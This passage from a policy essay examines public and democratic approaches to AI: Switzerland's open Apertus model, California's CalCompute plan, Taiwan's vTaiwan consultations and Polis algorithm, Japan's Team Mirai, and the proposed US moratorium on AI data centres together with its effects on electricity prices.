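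To test this, the developers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times. Apertus generally reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. But it could recite 22 of the 10,672 test passages almost word for word, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web has many copies of these texts, and small differences in their line breaks move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the words left out of another. The method should therefore protect an obscure novel better than a much-copied bestseller.

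Apertus's training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. Many of these languages have very little text online, so the count doesn't show how many the model can use well. The later training in answering users' requests covered 149 languages, and the tests covered 94. Apertus translated between German and six written forms of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language, better than Meta's Llama 3.3 did.

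### How good is it?

The table gives the developers' own results for Apertus and three other models. OLMo 2, the only other fully open model here, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, 15 languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
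| Regional knowledge, 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

Apertus was well behind Llama and Qwen on all of these, even in languages other than English, although the Llama and Qwen models had come out in 2024. The developers point out that most rivals had extra training on problems with checkable answers, which Apertus had not yet had. OLMo 2 beat Apertus in English knowledge and mathematics with fewer than half as many parameters. A model can evidently be fully open without state funding. Public funding probably mattered more for the range of languages, because the Seattle institute that developed OLMo 2 has little reason to support Romansh.

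In July 2026 the team released version 1.5, which can handle images and sound and reasons better. An engineer at Artificialy, which builds products on Apertus, estimates in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

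### Who uses it

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but one user can download a model many times. A better measure of use is the project's count of at least 70 outside organisations or services running it and more than a hundred adapted versions. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the company Artificialy adapted the smaller model for this. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and does not have to send them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

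Ticino could also have run Llama or Qwen on its own computers and kept its documents just as private. Apertus is strong in the national languages, and its training data is known. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a version of its Southeast Asian model on Apertus because the training data is known. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, but has not used it for clients. It found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers but still too often added claims its sources did not support.

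### California's plan for a plan

CalCompute began as a small part of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. An opinion piece supporting CalCompute in CalMatters (2025) called computing power "the highway system of the AI revolution". The comparison is good on access, since researchers cannot do much AI research without chips, but less good on cost, since AI chips are out of date in about five years and a highway lasts for decades.

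Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the legal text on Counsel Stack, it sets up a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The design must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", which seems to rule out simply renting capacity from Amazon. It must also include staff to run the platform and help people use it.

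The state's secretary of government operations, whom the governor appoints, would choose eight of the consortium's members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose three from labour organisations, and a Senate committee would choose three ethicists, consumer advocates or similar. The consortium would recommend who should run and use the cluster, estimate its cost, and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. It would then dissolve, and labour would have no seats in governing the cluster unless the Legislature created them.

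None of this takes effect until the Legislature provides money. In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that nobody had been appointed because there was no funding. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for an April hearing, includes a new post for other work under SB 53 but no item for CalCompute. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) also lists nothing for CalCompute, though this is not conclusive because the planning money would go to a different agency. The state's register of official reports showed no CalCompute plan in August. An outside group has asked for donations on Manifund, a charity funding site, to write the report itself.

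If the cluster had 10,000 GPUs, about as many as the Swiss supercomputer, it would cost $400 million, or about $10 per Californian, before electricity and staff, assuming a price of $40,000 per GPU with the building included. A state can fund such a project if it chooses to, as New York did in 2024 when it committed $275 million of state money to Empire AI, a computing centre for its universities.

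California's colleges have started sharing computing power without CalCompute. The San Diego Supercomputer Center helps run a network in which each campus buys its own machines and shares them with the others. In March 2026, the network had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses (SDSC, 2026). Even if these were all in one building and as fast as the Swiss GPUs, they would need about eight months to train Apertus. They are better suited to smaller experiments and to running models that others have trained. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some colleges are designing their own alternatives to ChatGPT while still working with commercial providers.

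### Owning, regulating, breaking up or sharing out

Hughes wants advanced AI to become a public utility. It could be publicly owned, like a city waterworks, or privately owned with state-controlled prices, like some electricity companies. Both models differ from antitrust, which tries to increase competition, and from universal basic compute, which would give every person a share of AI computing capacity.

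Suppose a company sells the best AI model for $200 a month, far more than it costs to run. If the model were publicly owned, a public body would set the price and decide what to develop next. It could charge $20, or give priority to hospitals. It would also have to pay for the next model and bear the loss if that model failed.

Under utility regulation, the company would keep the model, but a commission would limit the price to cost plus a reasonable profit and require the company to serve every customer on fair terms. This works well for electricity, which hardly changes from one decade to the next. Regulating a product that companies replace every few months would be much harder, because the commission would still be calculating the cost of the old model when the new one arrived. A strict duty to serve everyone would also clash with refusing customers who might misuse the model.

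In an antitrust case, a court could ban exclusive contracts or split the company up, and the price would fall if rivals then undercut it. The owners would still be private investors seeking profit, and more competitors might well speed up the race and leave less time for safety tests. Courts are also reluctant to break up a company whose market is changing. An American judge found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google.

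Sam Altman floated universal basic compute on the *All-In* podcast in 2024. He imagined that everyone might get a share of the computing capacity behind a future OpenAI model, which they could use, sell or give away. If each American received one GPU hour a month, the scheme would need about 470,000 GPUs running continuously. At an assumed $2 an hour, each share would sell for $24 a year.

Unlike $24 in cash, a share of computing would gain value if AI capacity became scarce and expensive. But someone who has lost a salary needs rent money first. A slice of OpenAI's model is in effect a voucher for OpenAI's product, and the company would still decide what the model does.

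James Muldoon, a British-based political theorist, goes further in *Platform Socialism* (2022), arguing that the people who use and work for digital platforms should own and govern them. He objects that regulation and antitrust only try to make the market work better. Under his plan, which is not simply nationalisation, a city might own its ride-hailing app, a cooperative might run a delivery service, and larger bodies would manage what has to be national or global. Muldoon wants to replace the private companies rather than add a public option beside them, as CalCompute would.

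His idea suits a taxi app, which a city can afford and whose drivers and passengers live nearby. It is harder to apply to the most advanced AI, because no city could pay for such a system and its hundreds of millions of users could not govern it very directly.

### What public money can buy

At the same $2 an hour, the Swiss computing time was worth about $20 million. Adding the 20 million francs brings the programme's total to roughly $45 million, or $5 per Swiss resident. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI spent the equivalent of the Swiss total in a little over three days.

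Matching that $5 billion a year would cost about $550 per person in Switzerland but only $15 per person in the United States. The leading companies have since increased their spending greatly, but even ten times as much would cost $150 per American. The United States could therefore afford a public laboratory at the frontier, while Switzerland would need partners. The usual model for such a partnership is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, but its two dozen member countries together give it only a little over a billion francs a year.

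Whether a public model has to match the most capable models depends on what it is for. Ticino needs accurate translations, and a small model from 2025 can provide them. Researchers need models they can examine in detail. In Marketplace (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes building models from scratch, because commercial ones are closed, to study how to keep models from explaining bioweapons. Apertus is good enough for much of this work, though not for studying dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

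Apertus does nothing to advance Hughes's larger aim of public ownership of the most powerful models. OpenAI's profits and decisions would be the same if Apertus did not exist. Apertus is decent evidence that public institutions can build a useful model cheaply, but it is weak evidence on whether they could run a leading one.

Critics who call the project a waste ask why taxpayers should pay for a weaker model than those Meta and Alibaba have given away. The project also used six million GPU hours that could have gone to other work, about 6% of what the whole Swiss supercomputer can do in a year. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges that there is debate about how to divide the computing time. The best reply to the critics is that Meta and Alibaba can stop giving their models away, while a country that has trained its own has the expertise to do it again. That seems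 worth $5 per person, though it would be a poor reason to spend billions.

Publishing the weights of a public model at the frontier would be riskier than publishing those of Apertus. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, and anyone with modest skill can remove its safety training. The Swiss developers accept this and did not try to make Apertus resist deliberate trickery. The risk is small because Apertus is far behind the best models. But if a model could help someone design a pathogen, Wood's preference for measures that people can halt or reverse would count against publishing its weights. A government that kept the weights secret, however, would lose the openness that makes Apertus easy to trust.

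Openness is also the main reply to the fear of political control. If ministers slanted Apertus before an election, researchers could examine the changes, and anyone could keep using the old version. But a government that runs a chat service can still give the model hidden instructions, and an authoritarian government could read what people ask.

The Swiss team wrote a charter of eleven principles for Apertus and surveyed the public on whether chatbots should follow them. On average, 97% of those with an opinion said yes. The developers concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but principles such as "Preventing Harm" and "Respectful Communication" would get wide support in almost any country. The team then trained Apertus to follow the charter on controversial subjects, using Alibaba's Qwen, another AI model, to score how well answers fitted it.

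## Citizens deciding on technology: Taiwan's online deliberation

The Swiss developers asked the public to approve principles they had already written. Technoprogressives want people to have more say than that. "Democratic control" of a technology can mean that voters elect legislators who regulate it, that workers bargain over how their employers use it, or that a government asks citizens to help write the rules. A government can do this by opening an online discussion to everyone or by choosing a small group at random. Taiwan has tried both, and Hughes draws on its experiments.

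The open discussions grew out of a protest in 2014, when students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. The government then invited them to create a better way for it to communicate with young people. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), a community of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") built the platform, vTaiwan, in 2015. Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped run the protesters' communications network, moderated discussions and became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016.

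### Asking the public about Uber

UberX let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars, which Taiwan's transport ministry considered illegal. vTaiwan's authority had come from getting all the domestic parties to a dispute to take part and agree. Tang found that this did not work for Uber, and the organisers began with an online poll.

*UberX*, the original consultation page, asked whether the service needed to obey the same laws as taxis and rental cars. Participants wrote short statements that began "I feel" and expressed a single opinion, and they voted agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They could not reply to one another, which Tang thinks removes much of the motivation for trolling.

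The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, use daily records of the voting, which ran from mid-July to mid-August 2015. They count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. On g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, vTaiwan's volunteers later claimed more than 4,000 participants. Only about 100 people wrote statements.

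### How Polis finds agreement

vTaiwan ran the poll on Polis, an open-source program from Seattle. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that it stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, the program fills the gap with the average vote on it. It drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

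The program then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike sit close together. It tries dividing them into two to five groups and keeps the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct. It doesn't analyse the text of the statements, so it works in any language.

Suppose nine people, A to I, vote on three statements. A to F are Uber passengers and G to I are taxi drivers, though the program does not receive this information.

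| Person | "Uber is better than a taxi" | "The government should ban Uber" | "Every driver needs passenger insurance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| E | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| F | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| G | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| H | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| I | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If the program is set to find two groups, it separates A–F from G–I. Passengers who disagree about insurance are 2 units apart on the map, but every passenger is at least 2.8 units from every taxi driver, because passengers and drivers disagree on both of the other statements.

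Six people agree that Uber is better and six agree about insurance, so an ordinary poll would rank the two statements equally. Polis estimates the probability that each group will agree with a statement by adding one to the group's agree votes and dividing by its total votes plus two. These additions prevent a handful of votes from producing a probability of 0% or 100%. Polis then multiplies the groups' probabilities.

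| Statement | Passengers | Taxi drivers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber is better | 7/8 | 1/5 | 0.175 |
| Ban Uber | 1/8 | 4/5 | 0.100 |
| Passenger insurance | 5/8 | 3/5 | 0.375 |

The insurance statement scores more than twice as high as "Uber is better", because about two-thirds of each group supports it. Adding a hundred more passengers could not raise the score of "Uber is better" above 0.2 while the taxi drivers rejected it.

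In the real poll, people divided into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. Tang recalls that both began to write more moderate statements in order to win support. Opponents, for example, moved on to the complaint that the ministry fined other unlicensed drivers but not Uber's. The best-known bridging statement urged the government to use Uber's arrival to make taxis as good as Uber. It won 95% support across the groups, according to extracts from Tang's own account in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*

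Moats and Tseng doubt that there were two camps. The program found four groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third, and the simplest statements for and against Uber appeared shortly afterwards. They suspect that showing people two camps encouraged them to join one, though they cannot prove it. The developers' own figures partly support their doubt, since the map's two dimensions captured only about 28% of the variation in the votes.

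Moderators also had considerable influence. They wrote the first ten statements, reworded others and deleted many, including several long complaints that the ministry had ordered Uber to stop and then done nothing. Small and colleagues admit that Polis depends on "benevolent moderators", although it is meant to take agenda-setting away from the people in charge.

### What entered the regulations

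On 27 August 2015 Jaclyn Tsai, the minister responsible for vTaiwan, brought the parties together for a live-streamed meeting. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) lists transport, tax and commerce officials, academics, Uber's managers and lawyer, the company Taiwan Taxi, and Ming-Hsiung Wang, who chaired Taipei's taxi association.

The moderator presented six widely supported recommendations and admitted that some of them contradicted each other. Both sides found encouragement in the results. Uber emphasised that 80% to 90% of participants wanted new regulations. In its written analysis of the poll, Uber reported that 81% of its users but only 34% of other people agreed with a statement about its safety, and attributed the gap largely to misunderstandings among non-users. The ministry replied at the meeting that Uber was running a taxi business because it set the prices and assigned the drivers.

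Both groups thought that safety was very important, but they disagreed about whether Uber was safe, which is the question a regulator has to decide. This is a weakness of looking for consensus. The meeting was better at getting specific facts and promises. One participant kept asking which company insured Uber's passengers. Nobody from Uber could answer, but its lawyer promised to show the policy to Tsai's office.

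Shareable reports that Uber also agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences, and Taiwan Taxi offered better service in return for more flexible fares. On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. From July, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and high-end taxis booked by app became legal if they did not undercut existing fares.

Uber's dispute with the government continued. The legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services to NT$25 million (about $800,000). Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later through rental-car companies. In 2019 the ministry proposed that rental cars charge by the hour or day and return to their garage after each trip. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei, according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2019). In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry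 had excluded it, its drivers and its customers from the consultation on this change.

Uber now operates as a registered taxi fleet, which Tang presents as the successful outcome of the process. This arrangement meets the public's demands for tax, registration and insurance. But the ministry already wanted to treat Uber as a taxi business before the meeting, and it achieved this with fines and a rule it wrote without Uber's drivers. The deliberation probably made more difference to ordinary taxis, which gained looser rules that might otherwise have taken much longer.

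### A tiger without teeth

vTaiwan could only advise. In 2016 about 450 people helped break a four-year deadlock over selling alcohol online. They agreed that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores, so that children could not easily get hold of alcohol. The government put this into a draft bill, but a new administration withdrew all pending bills and this one never came back. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth".

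vTaiwan claimed on its website that 80% of its cases had led to "decisive government action". This figure is little guide to how hard the cases were, because officials chose which questions to submit. The administration that took office in 2016 used vTaiwan only for the digital economy, although one of g0v's founders wanted it to handle pension and labour reform. One practical reason for the restriction was that people who cared about digital questions were likely to be online. But the restriction also kept the public out of decisions that affected far more people.

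Use of vTaiwan faded. Its volunteers had counted 26 cases by the end of February 2018, and no more by August. A legislator from the governing party said it had come "close to death" at times. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a later vTaiwan discussion of AI regulation, in which Polis found five opinion groups. Much of the activity moved to Join, a government petition site that had nearly five million users by 2018. Participating agencies must answer any Join petition with more than 5,000 signatures point by point, though they can still reject the request.

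The Uber poll reached about one Taiwanese person in 13,000. A random sample of that size would be enough for an accurate opinion poll, but these participants volunteered. Taxi drivers who worked twelve-hour shifts and rarely went online had less chance to take part than students who used Uber. Requiring support from every group protects a minority that takes part, but not people who never heard about the vote.

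### The 2024 assembly on scams and deepfakes

A citizens' assembly invites people at random and gives them time to discuss a subject. In 2024 Taiwan had a flood of online advertisements in which fake celebrities, often AI-generated, promoted fraudulent investments. The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. Participedia reports 1,760 valid responses, and 447 of the respondents took part in 44 online groups on 23 March.

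Tang describes the participants as "statistically the same as the wider polity". Organisers can match a group to the population by age, sex and region, but fewer than 1% of the people they texted gave a valid response. Those who did were probably more interested in the subject or more trusting of the government than those who did not. Twelve of the groups also included digital practitioners. The assembly was still much closer to a cross-section of Taiwan than the Uber poll was.

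Software moderated the discussions, and participants had to persuade the others in their group before an idea could advance. The official subject was wider than fraud. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists false information, deepfakes and forged media among the problems, and includes self-regulation by large platforms as one topic. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also says, in its assessment of the assembly, that citizens discussed how to balance self-regulation with government oversight.

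In interviews, Tang has described more specific proposals. Platforms would label an advertisement as a probable scam unless an identifiable person had signed it. If a platform showed an unsigned advertisement and somebody lost money, the platform would owe them the full amount. One group suggested slowing connections to foreign platforms that ignored the rules.

In July 2024 the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. It requires large platforms to verify advertisers, disclose who paid for an advertisement, label deepfakes and remove scams promptly after an official notice. Platforms that fail to comply can share liability for victims' losses. These rules closely resemble the assembly's proposals, but Taiwan had already introduced similar ones for investment advertisements in 2023. The assembly therefore probably gave the government public backing against the platforms rather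 than a new policy. That backing was useful because many people in Taiwan fear censorship.

By June 2025, fake celebrity advertisements had fallen from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ministry credited AI detection. The new law surely helped too, since a platform that might have to compensate victims has reason to act on what the detectors find.

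### Tang and Weyl's "Plurality"

Tang turned Taiwan's experience into a general theory in the 2024 book *Plurality*, written with the American economist Glen Weyl and many volunteers. They want technology to help people cooperate across their differences. The book's chapter *Policy* proposes that governments and charities spend about 1% of GDP on public digital research and infrastructure, or nearly a trillion dollars a year worldwide. The money would mostly support open-source and civic groups working across borders, so Tang and Weyl rely less on the national state than Hughes does.

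They also favour quadratic voting, which Taiwan uses to help select projects in an annual public competition, the Presidential Hackathon. Each person gets a budget of credits, and the number of credits needed to vote for a project is the square of the number of votes cast for it. With 100 credits, a voter could give ten votes to one project or five votes to each of four projects. People can show how strongly they feel, but putting all their credits behind a favourite gives them fewer votes in total. Polis cannot register strength of feeling, because it counts mild agreement the same as passionate conviction.

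### Are algorithms easier to correct than officials?

Hughes would go further than consultation. The IEET summary of a talk he gave in spring 2026 describes algorithmic governance as "more fixable than biased human institutions". In his 2017 article *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, he argued that bureaucracies are already a kind of algorithm that officials carry out on paper.

Good evidence supports part of his claim. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used predicted medical costs to estimate who was most ill. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it passed over many Black patients. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program's bias could be measured more precisely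 and corrected more quickly than prejudice among thousands of doctors.

But mistakes get corrected only if someone in power wants to correct them. From 2015 Australia's government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming unemployment benefit. They would then receive a demand for money they did not owe. The mistake was easy to see, but the government kept the system running until 2019 despite years of complaints, and wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

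A faulty program also repeats its mistake everywhere until somebody stops it, whereas an unfair official can do only so much damage in a day and a colleague may decide differently. The program's victims therefore need to be able to appeal to a human with the authority to overrule it, as Wood's principle of contestability would require. Hughes concedes part of the point, since the talk's summary ends by calling control of the algorithms "a question of political power".

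He also proposes "digital citizenship agents", presumably AI assistants that would follow politics and take part on a citizen's behalf. An agent could read a 600-page bill and alert a nurse to the two clauses that affect her. If it also cast her vote, it would have to rely on her existing views, whereas the Taiwanese assembly asked people to listen and perhaps change their minds. Millions of agents from one company would also give that company, or anyone who hacked it, a great opportunity to influence elections.

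His proposal for "automated sousveillance" is more convincing. Sousveillance means watching the powerful from below, and Brazilian volunteers started a version in 2016 with Rosie, a program that checks politicians' expense claims and publicises suspicious ones. Rosie works because Brazil publishes the claims. To avoid this scrutiny, a government could stop publishing its records while continuing to watch everyone else, so citizens would need both the software and a legal right to the data.

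### Newer trials and Team Mirai

AI is already making it easier to listen to large numbers of people. In *How technology can help save democracy*, a 2026 podcast by West and Noveck, the political technologist Beth Noveck explains that a small team in Brazil's Senate uses AI to sort questions from the public. Most of the questions senators ask at hearings now come from these submissions. California consulted residents online after the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires and has since done so three more times on other subjects.

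Noveck contrasts this with an American consultation on internet regulation in 2017, which received 22 million comments, too many for officials to read. AI could now summarise them in an afternoon. However, New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake, and AI has made convincing fakes much easier to write. Consultations will increasingly need to check that participants are real people, which is difficult without discouraging those who want to stay anonymous.

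AI can also help with drafting. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which a language model read British participants' opinions and wrote statements for their groups to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage is modest, but a program can serve thousands of groups at once. The experiment did not show whether a government would act on what the groups agreed on.

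In Japan, supporters of these methods have run for office themselves. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, founded the party Team Mirai ("Team Future") in May 2025. It uses AI to collect and sort suggestions from the public, and volunteers can propose changes to its manifesto online. Anno won its first seat that July, in an upper house election where the party received about 2.6% of the proportional vote. In February 2026 it won 11 of the 465 lower house seats, a surprising result for a new party (Cho 2026, interview with Anno for HuffPost Korea).

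Online deliberation does not fully explain Team Mirai's 11 seats. The party also stood out by declining to promise a cut in the consumption tax when its main rivals did, which appealed to voters worried about public debt. Its openness does continue between elections. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that the party published 77 targets for its central departments for the last quarter of 2026 and rated 4 as achieved and 44 as on track by 30 October. The party wrote both the targets and the ratings, so voters can see what it is working on but have to judge for themselves whether the targets were worth setting.

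Like vTaiwan, Team Mirai depends on rules that other politicians control. In October 2026 the two governing parties and the opposition Democratic Party for the People agreed on a plan to abolish 31 of the lower house's 176 proportional seats. All 11 of Team Mirai's seats are proportional. J-CAST News (2026) reports that Anno welcomed another part of the plan, a formula that would match seats more closely to votes, but warned that the cut would make it harder for new parties to emerge. Team Mirai has too few seats to block the bill, which the three parties submitted on 12 November, according to Nippon.com's *Japan's Ruling Parties, DPFP Submit Lower House Seat Cut Bill* (2026).

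## Halting or steering AI data centres: the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

A public share in AI, a token tax and a state-owned model all depend on continued AI development. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres, where companies train and run their models, until Congress regulates AI. Much of the American left supports the proposal, but most technoprogressives do not.

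### What the bill would stop

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill, would halt work on any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It would also halt work on sites above 20 megawatts (enough power for about 16,000 homes) if they have liquid cooling or server racks that use a lot of power. The halt would cover half-finished buildings and upgrades to existing data centres, probably including replacing chips with better ones.

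The bill does not exempt public bodies. California could not build the CalCompute cluster even if it used less than 20 megawatts, because it would still be used to develop AI at scale. Plans to make AI a public utility would therefore be delayed along with OpenAI's projects.

The freeze would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met three sets of conditions:

- Federal officials would have to approve AI products as safe and effective before release.
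- The government would need policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share AI companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the communities affected could reject them.

Nobody knows how to meet the second condition in full. But a later Congress could repeal the freeze without meeting any of the conditions, so the bill's main effect would be to change what happens when Congress does nothing. Companies can now build unless Congress stops them, but under the bill they would have to wait until Congress let them. That would take the president's signature and usually 60 of the 100 senators, so the "temporary" freeze could last for years.

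To keep the industry from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban would take effect immediately, so the United States would be demanding that countries such as Kenya and Japan pass laws it had not passed itself.

Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions went to committees. After Democrats won the House and Senate in November, a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on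 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium. His committee is one of the two handling the House bill, and he would normally become its chair in January. But like the wealth fund bill, the moratorium bill expires that month, and President Trump, who promotes data centres, could veto a reintroduced version.

### The pauses that took effect

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered officials to stop issuing certain permits for data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while the state studies their effects on the grid, water, air and climate. Large projects waiting for a grid connection in the state, including data centres, total more than 12 gigawatts, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). That is over a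 third of New York's peak demand, though developers never build many of the projects they propose.

Hochul's office promised that the pause would last no more than a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order itself has no such limit. In June, the legislature had already passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, separate electricity and water rates for data centres, and labour protections. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that the bill had still not reached the governor by 2 December.

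Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Most moratoriums in force are local. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office counted more than 100 by March in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). More than ten counties in solidly Republican Indiana have one.

One weakness of local bans is that developers can build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers moving a project across the state line in response to opposition in Memphis. A new data centre can also raise bills throughout a utility's territory, so residents of a town that refuses one may still help pay for a data centre in a neighbouring town.

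### A pause as leverage

Many supporters see stopping construction as a way to win other changes. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes a moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control of AI. A moratorium would give companies that want to build a reason to accept rules they now resist.

One problem with this argument is that a Congress willing to pass the moratorium could presumably pass the safeguards directly. Supporters can reply that people agree more readily on stopping construction than on the details of AI law. Polling partly supports them. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans, including most Republicans, opposed data centres in their own area, though some of them may accept data centres elsewhere. Another problem is that the companies could spend money on getting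 the moratorium repealed, which would cost them far less than sharing their wealth.

Ro Khanna rejected a moratorium in favour of a "Singapore model" that would steer data centres towards renewable energy and careful use of water, according to Gambino in *‘Slow this thing down’*. But Singapore's model began with a moratorium. The country stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with strict efficiency standards. The pause gave the government leverage, though it also sent developers across the border to Johor in Malaysia, where data centres multiplied.

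The bill's sponsors also hope to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Limiting data centres is a practical approach because an inspector can spot a giant building with its own substation much more easily than a dangerous training run. But existing data centres would keep running, and a company could divert computers from serving customers to training a more powerful model. China also makes its own chips. A freeze would therefore slow the development of the most capable systems without stopping it, and the delay would help only if governments used it to agree on safety rules.

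### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter for the bill's supporters, says that data centres' energy demand will triple by 2028. This is at the high end of the best estimates. In 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that American data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. Its newer projection, which Cohen cites, is that they will use 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity by 2030.

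The effect on prices is harder to establish. Quartz (2026) reported that electricity bills near data centre hubs had risen by as much as 267% over five years. That figure comes from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which are only part of a household's bill, and it describes the worst locations. The average price American households paid for electricity rose by roughly 30% between 2020 and 2025.

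Data centres have clearly raised costs in PJM, the power market that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Chicago. PJM holds yearly auctions to secure enough power plants for the future. Its independent monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of three auctions, nearly half the total, to data centres. That is about $115 per resident per year, though businesses pay part of it. However, a 2025 study by Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises.

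The two findings are compatible. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must recover 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of sales.

| What happens | Data centre pays | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| The grid has spare capacity | 8.3 cents | 8.3 cents |
| The utility spends another $400 million a year, shared by all | 11.7 cents | 11.7 cents |
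| The data centre pays the $400 million itself | 20 cents | 10 cents |

American grids had more spare capacity in 2019 than they have now, so the older, reassuring results may not last. Canary Media cites a study for Virginia's legislature that found unconstrained growth in data centres would double the state's electricity use. It also found that data centres were paying their fair share at the time, but that future growth could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040. Electricity prices are a good reason to make companies pay for new lines and power plants, but a weaker reason to stop construction, because the measure in the last row of the table protects households without a ban.

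### Water and jobs

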